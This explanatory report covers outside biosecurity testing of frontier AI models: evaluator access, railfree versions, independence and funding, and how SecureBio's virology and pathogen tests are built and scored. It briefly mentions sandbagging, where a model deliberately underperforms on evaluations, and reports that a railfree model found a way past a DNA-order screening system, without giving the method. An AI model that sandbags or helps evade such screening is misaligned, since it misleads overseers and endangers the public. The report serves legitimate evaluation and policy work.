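# Third-party biosecurity evaluations of frontier AI models: the human pathogen and World-Class Biology tests

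## What is an outside biosecurity evaluation of an AI model?

In an outside (or third-party) biosecurity evaluation, an organisation that did not develop an AI model tests the model's knowledge and abilities in the parts of biology that someone could misuse. These tests often take place before release, while the developer can still change the model or its safeguards.

In April 2026 OpenAI gave SecureBio, a non-profit that writes and runs biosecurity tests, a week's access to two unreleased versions of its model GPT-5.5. OpenAI had switched off the filter that normally blocks hazardous biology queries. SecureBio ran four question-and-answer tests on the newer version, gave it tasks that required software tools, and had three of its own scientists question both versions for a total of about 22 hours. The newer version scored higher than the human specialists on all four knowledge tests, but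 it refused so many of the protein-design tasks that SecureBio could conclude little from them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanies the model, came out on 23 April, two weeks after SecureBio's access ended.

### Why biology, and why before release

Much of the biology that worries evaluators is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge can be used for good or harm. A vaccine researcher and someone who wanted to make an outbreak worse would both need to know how a virus infects cells and escapes the immune system. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, said in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information that goes into a bioweapon also goes into the antidote or the vaccine. A developer therefore can't easily make a model good at medicine without giving it some dangerous knowledge,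 but it can test how far the model's knowledge extends and then restrict a narrow part of it.

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for paying so much attention to biological risk. A virus can spread far beyond the place of an attack, which most weapons can't do, and cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have weakened material obstacles that used to protect the public. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also points out that a capable enough model might help a person whose procedure has just failed, which a website cannot do. It considers the risk low-probability but high-impact, so the case for testing rests more on the size of the possible harm than on its likelihood.

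Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A company that hosts its own model can tighten a filter after launch, but it can't do this for copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist at the research institute RAND, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team tested several open-weight models and found it cheap and fairly trivial to remove their safeguards.

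### The working vocabulary

The simplest kind of test is a static evaluation, in which the model answers a question without using tools. In an invented example, much milder than the real questions, a student runs a routine experiment and sees no result, and the model has to select all the true statements from a list of eight about the cause. Other static tests ask for a free-text answer, which a grader marks against a list of required points.

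An agentic evaluation gives the model a task with several steps and software to carry it out. In one task from ABC-Bench, a SecureBio set of such tests, the model must write working code that makes a laboratory robot carry out a standard procedure. In ReproBAIT, another SecureBio test, the model receives a scientific paper about a biological AI tool and must rebuild the tool. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol recovered on average 82% of the original tools' published performance on ReproBAIT. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk about SecureBio's work, Cai (2025) explains that the team builds each test to measure one specific capability and then combines tests to cover a given route to an attack.

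A model needs software, called a harness, to take a test. The harness passes on the instructions, supplies any tools the task allows and collects the answer. Small faults in the harness can change a score. The company Reflection ran SecureBio's tests on its own open-weight model, Beam, and on a dozen others. It noticed that some models copied a stray dollar sign from the answer template, which made the software treat clear answers as missing. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the team removed the dollar sign before marking, for every model.

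A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training. Training can continue after outside testers receive their copy, so the version they test may differ from the one the public gets. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio had several checkpoints and reported on one it understood to be representative of the launch model.

A model's test score is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions are, so an expert baseline, the scores of human specialists on the same questions, is useful for comparison. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), a SecureBio test of general laboratory knowledge, a model that answers 33% of the questions correctly beats the median specialist, according to SecureBio's figures in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The specialists answered questions that matched their expertise, while the models had to answer all 200.

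Developers can stop a hazardous answer from reaching the user in two ways. They can train the model to refuse, which means it replies by declining to help. They can also run a content filter, a separate system that reads the question or the answer and blocks it. Anthropic runs one that checks both in real time. During SecureBio's week with GPT-5.5, the content filter was off, but the model still refused some requests because it had been trained to. A railfree model, also called "helpful-only", has neither a content filter nor refusal training.

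It is not always obvious what should count as a refusal. SecureBio saw GPT-5.5 decline a request and then partly fulfill it. Reflection used two definitions in the same report. On one knowledge test, it counted only explicit statements of unwillingness. On BioTIER, a SecureBio test of whether models refuse the right things, it also counted replies that replaced the requested information with general background. Readers comparing refusal rates need to know which definition was used for each.

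### Capability, willingness and uplift

Capability, willingness and uplift are easy to confuse when reading test results. Capability is what a model can do, willingness is what it will do when asked, and uplift is how much better a person does with the model than without it. In practice, "without it" usually means with only internet access. A 2026 paper by Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, defines uplift as doing better than with internet-only resources.

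The three kinds of result can differ widely for one model, as they did for Beam. In capability, Beam scored 61% on SecureBio's test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of the 13 models that Reflection compared, though only one percentage point separated the top five. In willingness, it refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests on BioTIER, a higher share than all but one of the other models. Reflection also recruited 20 people without a scientific education and gave them five hours to write a plan for laboratory work on a dangerous virus. Ten had help from a Beam checkpoint and ten from a rival model, Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero. A reader might think Beam was the most dangerous open-weight model in the comparison if they saw only its capability score, or harmless if they saw only the last result.

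The trial had no group that used the internet alone, so it compares one model with another and does not measure uplift in the usual sense. Since 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, neither model can have helped most of them much in five hours. But one Kimi K3 user scored 56, and groups of ten are too small to show whether that was chance or a sign of what an occasional determined novice could achieve. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that the result is not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

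The difference between what a model can do and what it is willing to do is clearest when testers have both a safeguarded and a railfree version of the same model. On a task about getting past the screening of DNA orders, the safeguarded GPT-5.6 Sol refused, while the railfree version reached the highest score SecureBio had recorded. Testing only the safeguarded version would have produced a zero that reflected only the model's training to refuse. Knowledge tests can have the same problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions on dangerous pathogens, and its raw score on them counted refusals as failures, so the score could not measure what the model knew.

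This is why SecureBio asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training, in addition to versions close to what the public will use. Tests of the safeguarded versions indicate what an ordinary user would encounter, and tests of the others indicate what capabilities would remain if someone got past the safeguards, which is a realistic possibility with an open-weight model.

Uplift is harder to assess because it depends on the person as well as the model. After conversations with GPT-5.5, SecureBio judged that the model's tendency to steer risky questions towards general concepts probably limited its help to novices. An experienced scientist might still benefit, since a high-level research direction can be enough for someone who already knows the laboratory work. This was an expert judgement, made without a comparison group. Even a measured gain in planning would leave most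 of the work of an attack undone. Guerra points out in her interview with RAND that getting information from a model is one small step, and that a bad actor would still have to obtain materials and build, test and release an agent.

### How outside biology testing began

Developers ran the early studies with hired experts. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes how leading biosecurity specialists spent more than 150 hours over six months trying to get harmful biological information from the company's model. The model sometimes gave detailed, accurate, expert-level answers. This was infrequent in most of the areas they studied but more common in others. Anthropic concluded that new, impartial organisations should take on this kind of testing.

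One outside evaluator, the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, had worked with Anthropic and other developers since February 2023, and its executive chair described the work for a US Senate forum that December. According to Casagrande (2023), in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, the firm wrote several dozen questions and asked each at least ten times because a model's answer could change between attempts. The models answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time. Gryphon also tested versions that simulated models from several months or a year earlier. These did significantly worse, which suggested that the errors seen in 2023 would not last.

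Casagrande wrote that a model's knowledge did not by itself give an attacker an advantage, since a search engine or even a library might be just as useful. To test for an advantage, RAND and Gryphon had several teams plan a hypothetical attack on paper, some with a model and some with only the internet. In his preliminary account, the teams with a model did better on the operational side of the plan but no better on the science.

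OpenAI published a larger comparison in January 2024. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reports on 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 participants at student level. Everyone had internet access, and half of each group also had GPT-4. The biologists with model access used a research-only version that answered risky questions without refusing, a forerunner of today's railfree models. On a ten-point accuracy scale, average scores were higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI described the effect as a mild uplift at most. In the same year, Anthropic ran a small laboratory trial with eight people and basic procedures. It found no uplift, but the people with only the internet also did surprisingly well, which left little room for a model to improve the results.

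These results are now dated and provide little evidence about models two or more years newer. Studies with people are also expensive and tend to be too small to be conclusive. OpenAI said it stopped at 100 participants because of information hazards, cost and time. A question-and-answer test provides less information about uplift, but developers can repeat it on every new model and compare the scores.

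SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in April 2025, became the best-known test of this sort. Its 322 questions, some with images, cover practical virology, especially troubleshooting failed experiments, and leave out overtly hazardous material. Models quickly caught up with the expert baseline, and Anthropic reported that Claude went from below it to comfortably above it within a year.

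SecureBio had meanwhile begun to build private tests of knowledge that the VCT did not cover. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists three of them. The MBCT covers the everyday methods of a molecular biology laboratory. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) applies the VCT's approach to practical work with human pathogens that an expert panel rated as especially open to misuse. World-Class Biology (WCB) has 96 free-text questions on advanced biology that only a handful of specialists worldwide could be expected to know.

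Mueller and Donoughe, who lead SecureBio and its AI team, write that they want to move beyond testing a model's knowledge of biology to testing whether it expands what people could do with harmful biology. The HPCT and WCB only partly do this. They cover rarer or more sensitive knowledge than the VCT does, but they are still static tests of capability, and Mueller and Donoughe call it an open question how benchmark scores translate into real-world risk. SecureBio also licenses its tests to several developers, so a published score may come from a company's own run, as Beam's did, rather than from an outside evaluation.

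## Who does the testing, what access do they get, and how independent are they?

Few organisations can test a frontier model's biology capabilities before release. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop such models, says people who combine deep technical knowledge of AI with expertise in a field like biosecurity are rare. An evaluator also needs access to the model, which only the developer can provide before release. The developer therefore chooses who tests, for how long and on which version, and sometimes pays for the work.

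### The evaluators

According to Mueller and Donoughe, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have cited SecureBio's tests in safety documents for major releases. Some developers license the tests and run them in-house, so a citation doesn't necessarily mean that SecureBio tested the model. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio's own staff ran the tests and wrote a report.

Two government bodies also test models before release: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. OpenAI described their roles in a survey response published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. For OpenAI's model o3, the US institute tested cyber and biological capabilities, while the UK institute's tests included cyber and chemical capabilities. Both had access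 to early checkpoints and the final launch candidates.

The two institutes also examine safeguards in more detail than most outsiders can. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the institutes several versions of their content filters and information such as the filters' design, known weaknesses and the scores they assign. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the institutes' work, some of it on safeguards against biological misuse, led to concrete improvements in OpenAI's systems. Governments may also have relevant classified information, and the Frontier Model Forum says outside testing can be particularly helpful on classified subjects.

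Many of the other outside participants named in a system card have little to do with biology. METR specialises in testing how well models can work autonomously on software and AI research, and Apollo Research tests whether models scheme against their developers or users. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners, who were trying the model on real work rather than assessing its dangers.

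These few organizations are also connected. SecureBio has a biology research contract with CAISI and takes part in another contract to supply biology evaluations to the EU's AI Office. If SecureBio and a government body reach the same conclusion about a model, they may have used related tests, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than two independent results.

### From contract to published report

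Testing begins with a contract that outsiders seldom see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues write in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that developers usually negotiate access case by case and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. SecureBio has published the principles it follows. It asks some companies to cover the cost of testing and accepts no money from others. Companies may not train their models on any part of its tests, and SecureBio may change or decline an evaluation if it thinks protections against harmful use of its testing are inadequate.

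The developer then supplies the model. SecureBio wants the public version to have the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards that users will get. It also asks for a railfree version, but the two GPT-5.5 checkpoints from OpenAI both still had their trained refusals. For GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio received a railfree version of the launch candidate. It relied on what it was told about the checkpoint's identity, which its report describes as "stated to be the representative launch candidate".

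Evaluators usually have little time. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for six weekdays, from 2 to 9 April 2026. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that access periods of about a week are common. Outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

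A week is long enough to run existing tests but leaves little time to design new ones or find out why one failed. SecureBio ran each of its knowledge tests on GPT-5.5 at least ten times but did not systematically check whether a determined user could get around the safeguards. Longer access also has a drawback, because the model may change more between testing and release.

OpenAI switched off its content filters for both assessments, which made it easier to measure what the models could do but harder to judge how well they would be protected in use. SecureBio could not properly compare GPT-5.5's refusals with GPT-5.4's, because the older model's figures included blocks by the filters. The outside check of GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities came before release, but SecureBio tested its safeguards after OpenAI had released the model to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June.

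The developer may also advise on how to run the tests. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many evaluations used to treat models like chatbots. The developer's advice matters more now, because a model that uses tools can do badly just from being in an unfamiliar harness, and its developer is likely to know which harness suits it. An evaluator could underestimate the model by ignoring this advice, but simply following it would let the developer set the conditions of its own test. OpenAI gave SecureBio suggestions for getting the best performance out of GPT-5.6 Sol, and SecureBio says that it kept control of the methods.

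SecureBio sends its draft report to the developer, which can point out confidential business information for removal. Where public disclosure is appropriate, SecureBio then publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that the developer can't present SecureBio's findings out of context. If SecureBio later finds a mistake or changes its mind, it publishes a correction.

### What a railfree version adds

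GPT-5.5's trained refusals limited the testing even though the filters were off. Two of the three SecureBio scientists who questioned the model had difficulty assessing its knowledge of their own areas of virology because it refused to answer so often. They were the people best placed to recognise dangerous knowledge in those areas. On subjects outside virology, where the model refused less often, the newer checkpoint gave consistently strong and accurate answers.

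For GPT-5.6 Sol, the scientists could question a version that had no trained refusals. SecureBio reports that the model gave experts meaningful help with dual-use tasks, though its limited judgement meant it still needed human input. SecureBio had concluded more tentatively that GPT-5.5 might help experienced people. The stronger wording could mean that the newer model was more capable, or that SecureBio could see more of its capabilities. Without a version of GPT-5.5 that also had no trained refusals, there is no way to tell which.

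The railfree version also let SecureBio assess an ability that a refusal would have hidden. The launch candidate refused the task about DNA-order screening, but the railfree model found a way past one commercial screening system on most attempts. SecureBio's experts examined the answer and concluded that the method was already known and would be inconvenient for a malicious person to use, which made the ability somewhat less alarming.

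### How much access is enough?

Evaluators' access is hard to judge as sufficient or not because no agreed vocabulary exists for describing it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, which combine access to the model, information about it and time. With black-box access, the evaluator can only put questions to the model and read its output. Grey-box access adds partial information about how the model arrives at an answer, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. It also lets the evaluator fine-tune the model, or train it further on chosen material. White-box access gives the evaluator access to all the model's internal calculations.

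| Access level | What the evaluator can do with the model | What the developer discloses | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, including checkpoints and railfree versions, read its raw reasoning and turn filters off | Basic facts about training, instructions and tools, with more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune it and see word probabilities and filter responses | Also the detailed methods behind internal evaluations | At least 20 business days |
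| AL3 | Also inspect and alter its internal workings | Also the full internal reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

The GPT-5.5 assessment did not meet even AL1, because SecureBio had only about a week and no railfree version. The GPT-5.6 Sol assessment came closer, at least in the versions OpenAI supplied. Both still went well beyond ordinary practice. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, independent auditors typically use the same public interface as customers and rarely see training data, code or documentation.

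Charnock and colleagues believe developers can already provide AL2, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing safeguards can probably deal with those that remain. They think evaluators need more than black-box access because nobody can ask a model every possible question, so an evaluator who can only query it may miss a dangerous ability. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. Access to the model's internal activity may help an evaluator notice sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse than it could. But no outside evaluator appears to have tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model, so the evidence for their value comes from open models.

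Developers have reasons to be cautious about access. An outsider can use word probabilities to work out details of a model's design, and an evaluator that works for several companies might reveal one company's methods to another. A railfree model is also dangerous if the wrong people get it. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends giving assessors only the information they need, and only after they show they can protect it. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. They also admit that their levels rely on public information, so some private arrangements may give evaluators more access than they know.

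For biology tests, more time and railfree versions seem likely to help evaluators more than access to the model's internal workings. One benefit of seeing word probabilities is less random variation in scores, but SecureBio had already reduced this by repeating its tests. Its margins of error for GPT-5.5's four knowledge scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. There was more uncertainty about how many questions the model could have answered but refused to.

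Letting evaluators fine-tune a model matters more when its weights are open, because anyone who downloads it can do the same. It would make little sense to give them less freedom with the model than the public will have.

Access also affects what a score means. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, defines the test procedure to include the evaluator's access in the outline for its working group on biology evaluations (NTI, 2026). By that definition, scores from a railfree model and from a model that can refuse come from different procedures, even if the questions were identical.

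### The AEF-1 standard and the right to publish

Good access is of limited use if the developer can control the conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, has a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. SecureBio is a member of the forum, helped write the standard and has published an account of how it applies AEF-1.

AEF-1 requires that evaluators get enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluation is about. According to Charnock and colleagues, it also recommends sharing relevant background with them, such as the developer's own test results and the system's known vulnerabilities. SecureBio discloses which versions of a model it had access to and says publicly if its access was inadequate.

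SecureBio never accepts funding that depends on the results of its work, and it does not let any AI developer control its research through money or a role in the organisation. It also promises to disclose in every public report whether it received funding. The GPT-5.5 report that SecureBio posted online has no funding statement, but it predates these principles, which SecureBio set out after testing GPT-5.6 Sol.

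Under the rules on autonomy, the evaluator chooses the methods, does the analysis and writes the report. A developer can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but has no authority to remove results because they are unfavourable or show how well the model performed. SecureBio itself withholds hazardous details and says whether any redaction materially affects the conclusions. AEF-1 also sets rules for what a report must disclose.

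METR worked under different terms when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol's software and AI research abilities. It states in its report that it signed a standard confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. METR says both sides understood the review to be a check for confidential information, and that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But this understanding was informal, and OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR tells readers not to regard the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

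METR received more information that OpenAI could reasonably want to keep private, so SecureBio is not necessarily the more independent of the two. METR saw the model's raw reasoning, OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire about risk, and information about incidents inside the company. SecureBio's findings come mostly from its own questions and the model's replies, which contain fewer of OpenAI's secrets. The more an evaluator learns about a company, the more it usually has to clear with the company before publishing. Proposals for deeper access therefore need to include a firm right to publish conclusions, or the added access could leave evaluators less free to report what they find.

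METR disclosed the terms of one agreement, including a term that makes its own work look weaker, whereas SecureBio disclosed the principles it follows in all its assessments. Readers who can't see SecureBio's contracts have to trust that the contracts match those principles.

### SecureBio's ties to the developers

SecureBio does more for AI companies than assess their models. Mueller and Donoughe report that in 2025, besides licensing out its tests, it supplied developers with training datasets and lists of dangerous topics for filtering training data. Developers used this material directly in designing several frontier models. Mueller and Donoughe also report several grants from the "Foundation Model Forum", presumably meaning the Frontier Model Forum, which announced grant-making on AI and biological risk in June 2025.

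The argument that such ties compromise an evaluator draws on financial auditing. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing the company, and that it ignored signs of fraud. They cite auditing research which found that financial incentives systematically bias findings in management's favour, and argue that this can happen without outright fraud. AI evaluators are especially vulnerable to this bias because many are small and could come to rely on regular work from a single company.

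Another problem is that SecureBio's work on data may lead it to evaluate its own work. It designed BioTIER both to advise developers on what their models should exclude or refuse and to measure how well models follow that advice. If a developer uses SecureBio's lists to make a model safer and SecureBio then tests the model, a good result reflects well on both of them. The test might also miss any danger that SecureBio left off the lists. Mueller and Donoughe do not name the models that used the material, so readers can't tell which assessments this affects.

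SecureBio may not depend on any one developer, because it also has its government contracts and a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. But Mueller and Donoughe give no amounts, so readers can't judge how much losing a developer would matter. The loss would be an inconvenience if that client provided 5% of the budget, but could mean dismissing staff if it provided half.

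Helping developers filter dangerous material out of a model's training data may reduce risk more than another test would, and few people have the knowledge to do it. If every organisation that helped a developer became ineligible to assess models, the already small group of biology evaluators would shrink further. The Frontier Model Forum treats both kinds of work as legitimate for outside experts. It calls testing a developer's safety claims with independent methods "robustness" and adding expertise to the developer's own team "supplementation". It does not discuss what should happen when the same organisation does both for one company.

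SecureBio's main reply is that it discloses its interests and keeps control of its work. There is some evidence in its favour, because it publishes findings that a client might not welcome and that it could have described more gently to please OpenAI. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk requests on BioTIER, while the best models refuse over 90%, and that GPT-5.5 sometimes gave partly useful answers to tasks it had just declined.

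This reply is persuasive about individual reports but less so about the relationship as a whole. A rule against payment that depends on results covers the current assessment, but the developer still decides whether to invite the evaluator back. Unpaid evaluators face the same pressure, since an evaluator that loses access to unreleased models can no longer test them. Disclosure lets readers take these ties into account but doesn't remove them. Nothing in SecureBio's published reports suggests that it has softened a finding, but readers would be unlikely to see evidence if it had.

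### Pooled funding and levels of assurance

Koivula and Tlaie want to stop AI developers from paying their assessors directly. Companies would instead pay into a common fund, run by an independent non-profit, which would select and pay the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, this came to roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies, which they compare to the average audit fees of S&P 500 companies. The fund would also rotate assessors after a set period with one company and give them a protected way to report interference.

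Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial funding, perhaps by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. This makes SecureBio's grants from the Forum look somewhat better, because money that passes through an industry body ties an evaluator less closely to any single developer than a direct fee does. They want an independent administrator partly because competitors that pool their money can raise antitrust concerns. Under their plan, evaluators would still depend on companies for access to models, because a fund can pay for testing but can't make a company provide its model. Requiring access would take a legal duty or a binding commitment.

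Brundage and colleagues go further, proposing audits of the whole company. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and examine how it makes decisions, protects its models from theft and uses them internally. To protect independence, they call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

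The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They differ from the access levels in the table above, which describe what an evaluator receives.

At AAL-1, which the paper calls the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the organisation. Auditors take less on trust at each higher level, and at AAL-4 they can rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

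Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that would benefit from more demand for audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Brundage's AVERI. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but the problem it addresses is visible in SecureBio's work. SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol covered one system, and its relevance to the released model depended on a statement about which checkpoint was the launch candidate. The assessment would be AAL-1 at most on the paper's scale. An AAL-2 auditor would presumably want to confirm which checkpoint was tested, see the developer's own biology results and ask which unreleased models the developer's staff were already using.

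Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the conditions under which they remain valid, and to expire automatically when those conditions change. A biology assessment could expire, for example, if the developer introduced a new content filter or trained the model further after the evaluators' access ended. Under present arrangements, an outside evaluator may have no way of knowing that either has happened.

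## How are the human pathogen and World-Class Biology tests built?

SecureBio modelled the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) on its earlier Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). It has published far more about how it made the VCT, so much of what outsiders can know about the HPCT's design comes from material on the older test. In World-Class Biology (WCB), by contrast, the model writes its own answer instead of choosing from a list, and a grader compares that answer with an expert's notes.

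### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio wanted to measure the kind of help a researcher needs when an experiment fails. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* compares this to the help a doctoral student seeks when showing colleagues a picture of some cells and asking what to try next. Many other biology tests for AI models consist of exam-style questions about facts that a student could look up.

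The VCT's questions draw on fundamental knowledge (the underlying science), tacit knowledge (know-how that people pick up in laboratories and seldom write down) and visual knowledge (what someone needs to read a result from an image). Of the 322 questions, 221 include an image.

SecureBio recruited virologists, many of them at a scientific conference. Each had at least a year of graduate research experience, and the average was almost six years. They submitted more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work. SecureBio counts 68 contributors, while AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) gives 57. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. Non-experts then tried to answer the questions using web search, and SecureBio discarded any they could solve. Together, the review and the search test removed more than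 a third of the submissions.

SecureBio also wrote guidance for question writers, apparently for the same project. The guidance asked for questions that even a trained biologist from a different field could not answer with a fairly serious literature search. Writers could not use language models to draft their questions, partly because a model's developer might later train on what they typed in.

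Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, consider the VCT much more informative about risk than the other public biology tests that developers commonly use. In one of those, ProtocolQA, the model must find mistakes that the test's makers inserted into published laboratory procedures. Ho and Berg doubt that these mistakes resemble real ones and point out that an attacker could look up the correct procedure. The answers to VCT questions are harder to look up.

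Even so, a written test can only include tacit knowledge that somebody managed to put into words. Ho and Berg distinguish this from physical skill, which people learn by doing and which question-and-answer tests generally miss. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, which he wrote on leaving SecureBio for RAND, Donoughe says his team has found that scientists tend to overestimate how hard it is to write their knowledge down. If he is right, the VCT captures more of a virologist's expertise than a sceptic would expect, though it still can't show whether someone could do the work by hand.

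SecureBio excluded the most hazardous virology from the VCT, along with general molecular and cell biology, which every laboratory uses and which is not specific to virology. The remaining methods are all standard ones that scientists use every day for beneficial research. This made the VCT safer to share with other organisations, but a VCT score does not directly measure performance on the most dangerous subjects.

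"VCT scores" can come from different sets of questions. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on 350 SecureBio virology questions, while Reflection used a second edition, VCT-V2, and ran only the 107 of its 279 questions that need no image.

### All-or-nothing scoring

The VCT, the HPCT and the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) all use multiple-response questions. In the VCT and the MBCT, each question has four to ten statements. The model gets credit for a question only if it selects every true statement and no false ones, and its score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly.

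This makes guessing almost useless. A model that guessed at random on each of k statements would get the whole question right once in 2ᵏ attempts on average, which is 1 in 16 for four statements and 1 in 1,024 for ten. OpenAI also uses an older test, made with Gryphon Scientific, that has 60 ordinary multiple-choice questions with four options each. Random guessing would get about 15 of those right, compared with about one of 60 multiple-response questions with six statements each.

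The same rule makes small differences in knowledge look large. If a model judges each statement correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets a question with k statements fully right with probability pᵏ. On six-statement questions, a model that is 90% accurate per statement would get 53% fully right, and one that is 78% accurate would get about 22.5%. A difference of 12 percentage points in accuracy per statement becomes a difference of more than 30 points in the score.

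| Statements judged correctly | Score with 4 statements per question | Score with 6 | Score with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 6.3% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 78% | 37.0% | 22.5% | 8.3% |
| 90% | 65.6% | 53.1% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 73.5% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 94.1% | 90.4% |

Virologists averaged 22.1% on VCT questions from their own specialities, and GPT-5.5 scored 52%. On the assumptions above, someone who judged 78% of the statements correctly could score 22.1%, while a score of 52% would correspond to judging about 90% correctly. The virologists would then have misjudged a little over a fifth of the statements and the model about a tenth, which is a real difference but a smaller one than the gap between their scores.

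The calculation is only a guide, because real mistakes are not independent. All the statements in a question concern the same experiment, so someone who can't work out what went wrong may misjudge several of them. If mistakes always clustered like this, a model that judged 90% of statements correctly could score as high as 90%. Uneven difficulty lowers the score instead. A model that is 98% reliable on five statements and 50% reliable on the sixth also averages 90%, but it would get only 45% of such questions right. Nobody can therefore calculate the share of statements a model judged correctly from its published score.

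The strict rule makes practical sense because a researcher who fixes two of the three faults in an experiment will usually see it fail again, so partly correct advice may not help much. The disadvantage is that a model that gets one statement out of ten wrong receives the same score as a model with no knowledge of the subject.

Strict scoring also magnifies mistakes in the answer key. If the key had errors in 1% of statements, about 6% of six-statement questions would contain an error, and a model with perfect knowledge would score about 94%. If it had errors in 5% of statements, the same model would score below 74%.

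Each VCT answer represents the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio found a few cases in which AI models consistently disagreed with the answer key. SecureBio interprets virologists' low scores as evidence that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying what their colleagues would agree on. The scores could also be low because some answers reflect the habits of the few people who wrote and reviewed them. This can't be true of most questions, because models could not score above 50% on arbitrary answers unless they had seen the key. But it could be true of some, and those questions matter more as models approach the maximum score.

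### The human pathogen test and its molecular biology counterpart

The expert panel chose only influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses for the HPCT. The questions cover the same general areas of laboratory work as the VCT, so the main difference is which viruses they are about.

SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report describes the HPCT's subject and format but doesn't give the number of questions. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the version that Reflection received, dated 9 July 2026, has 100 questions, and a model gets credit only for selecting exactly the right set of statements. SecureBio keeps some questions from each of its tests entirely private, so its full collection may be larger.

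Unlike the VCT, the HPCT has no images. Evaluators can therefore give it to models that can't process pictures, but it doesn't test whether a model can recognise a problem from a photograph. Because the questions are only text, someone has also already put the relevant observations into words. A novice in a real laboratory might not know which details to mention, so a model that answers well when an expert describes the problem might be less useful to them.

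The MBCT, which is also text-only, covers the general methods that the VCT left out. Comparing a model's scores on the MBCT and the HPCT can help distinguish general laboratory knowledge from knowledge of dangerous viruses. For example, if a developer removed hazardous virology from a model's training data, it would hope for a lower HPCT score and about the same MBCT score.

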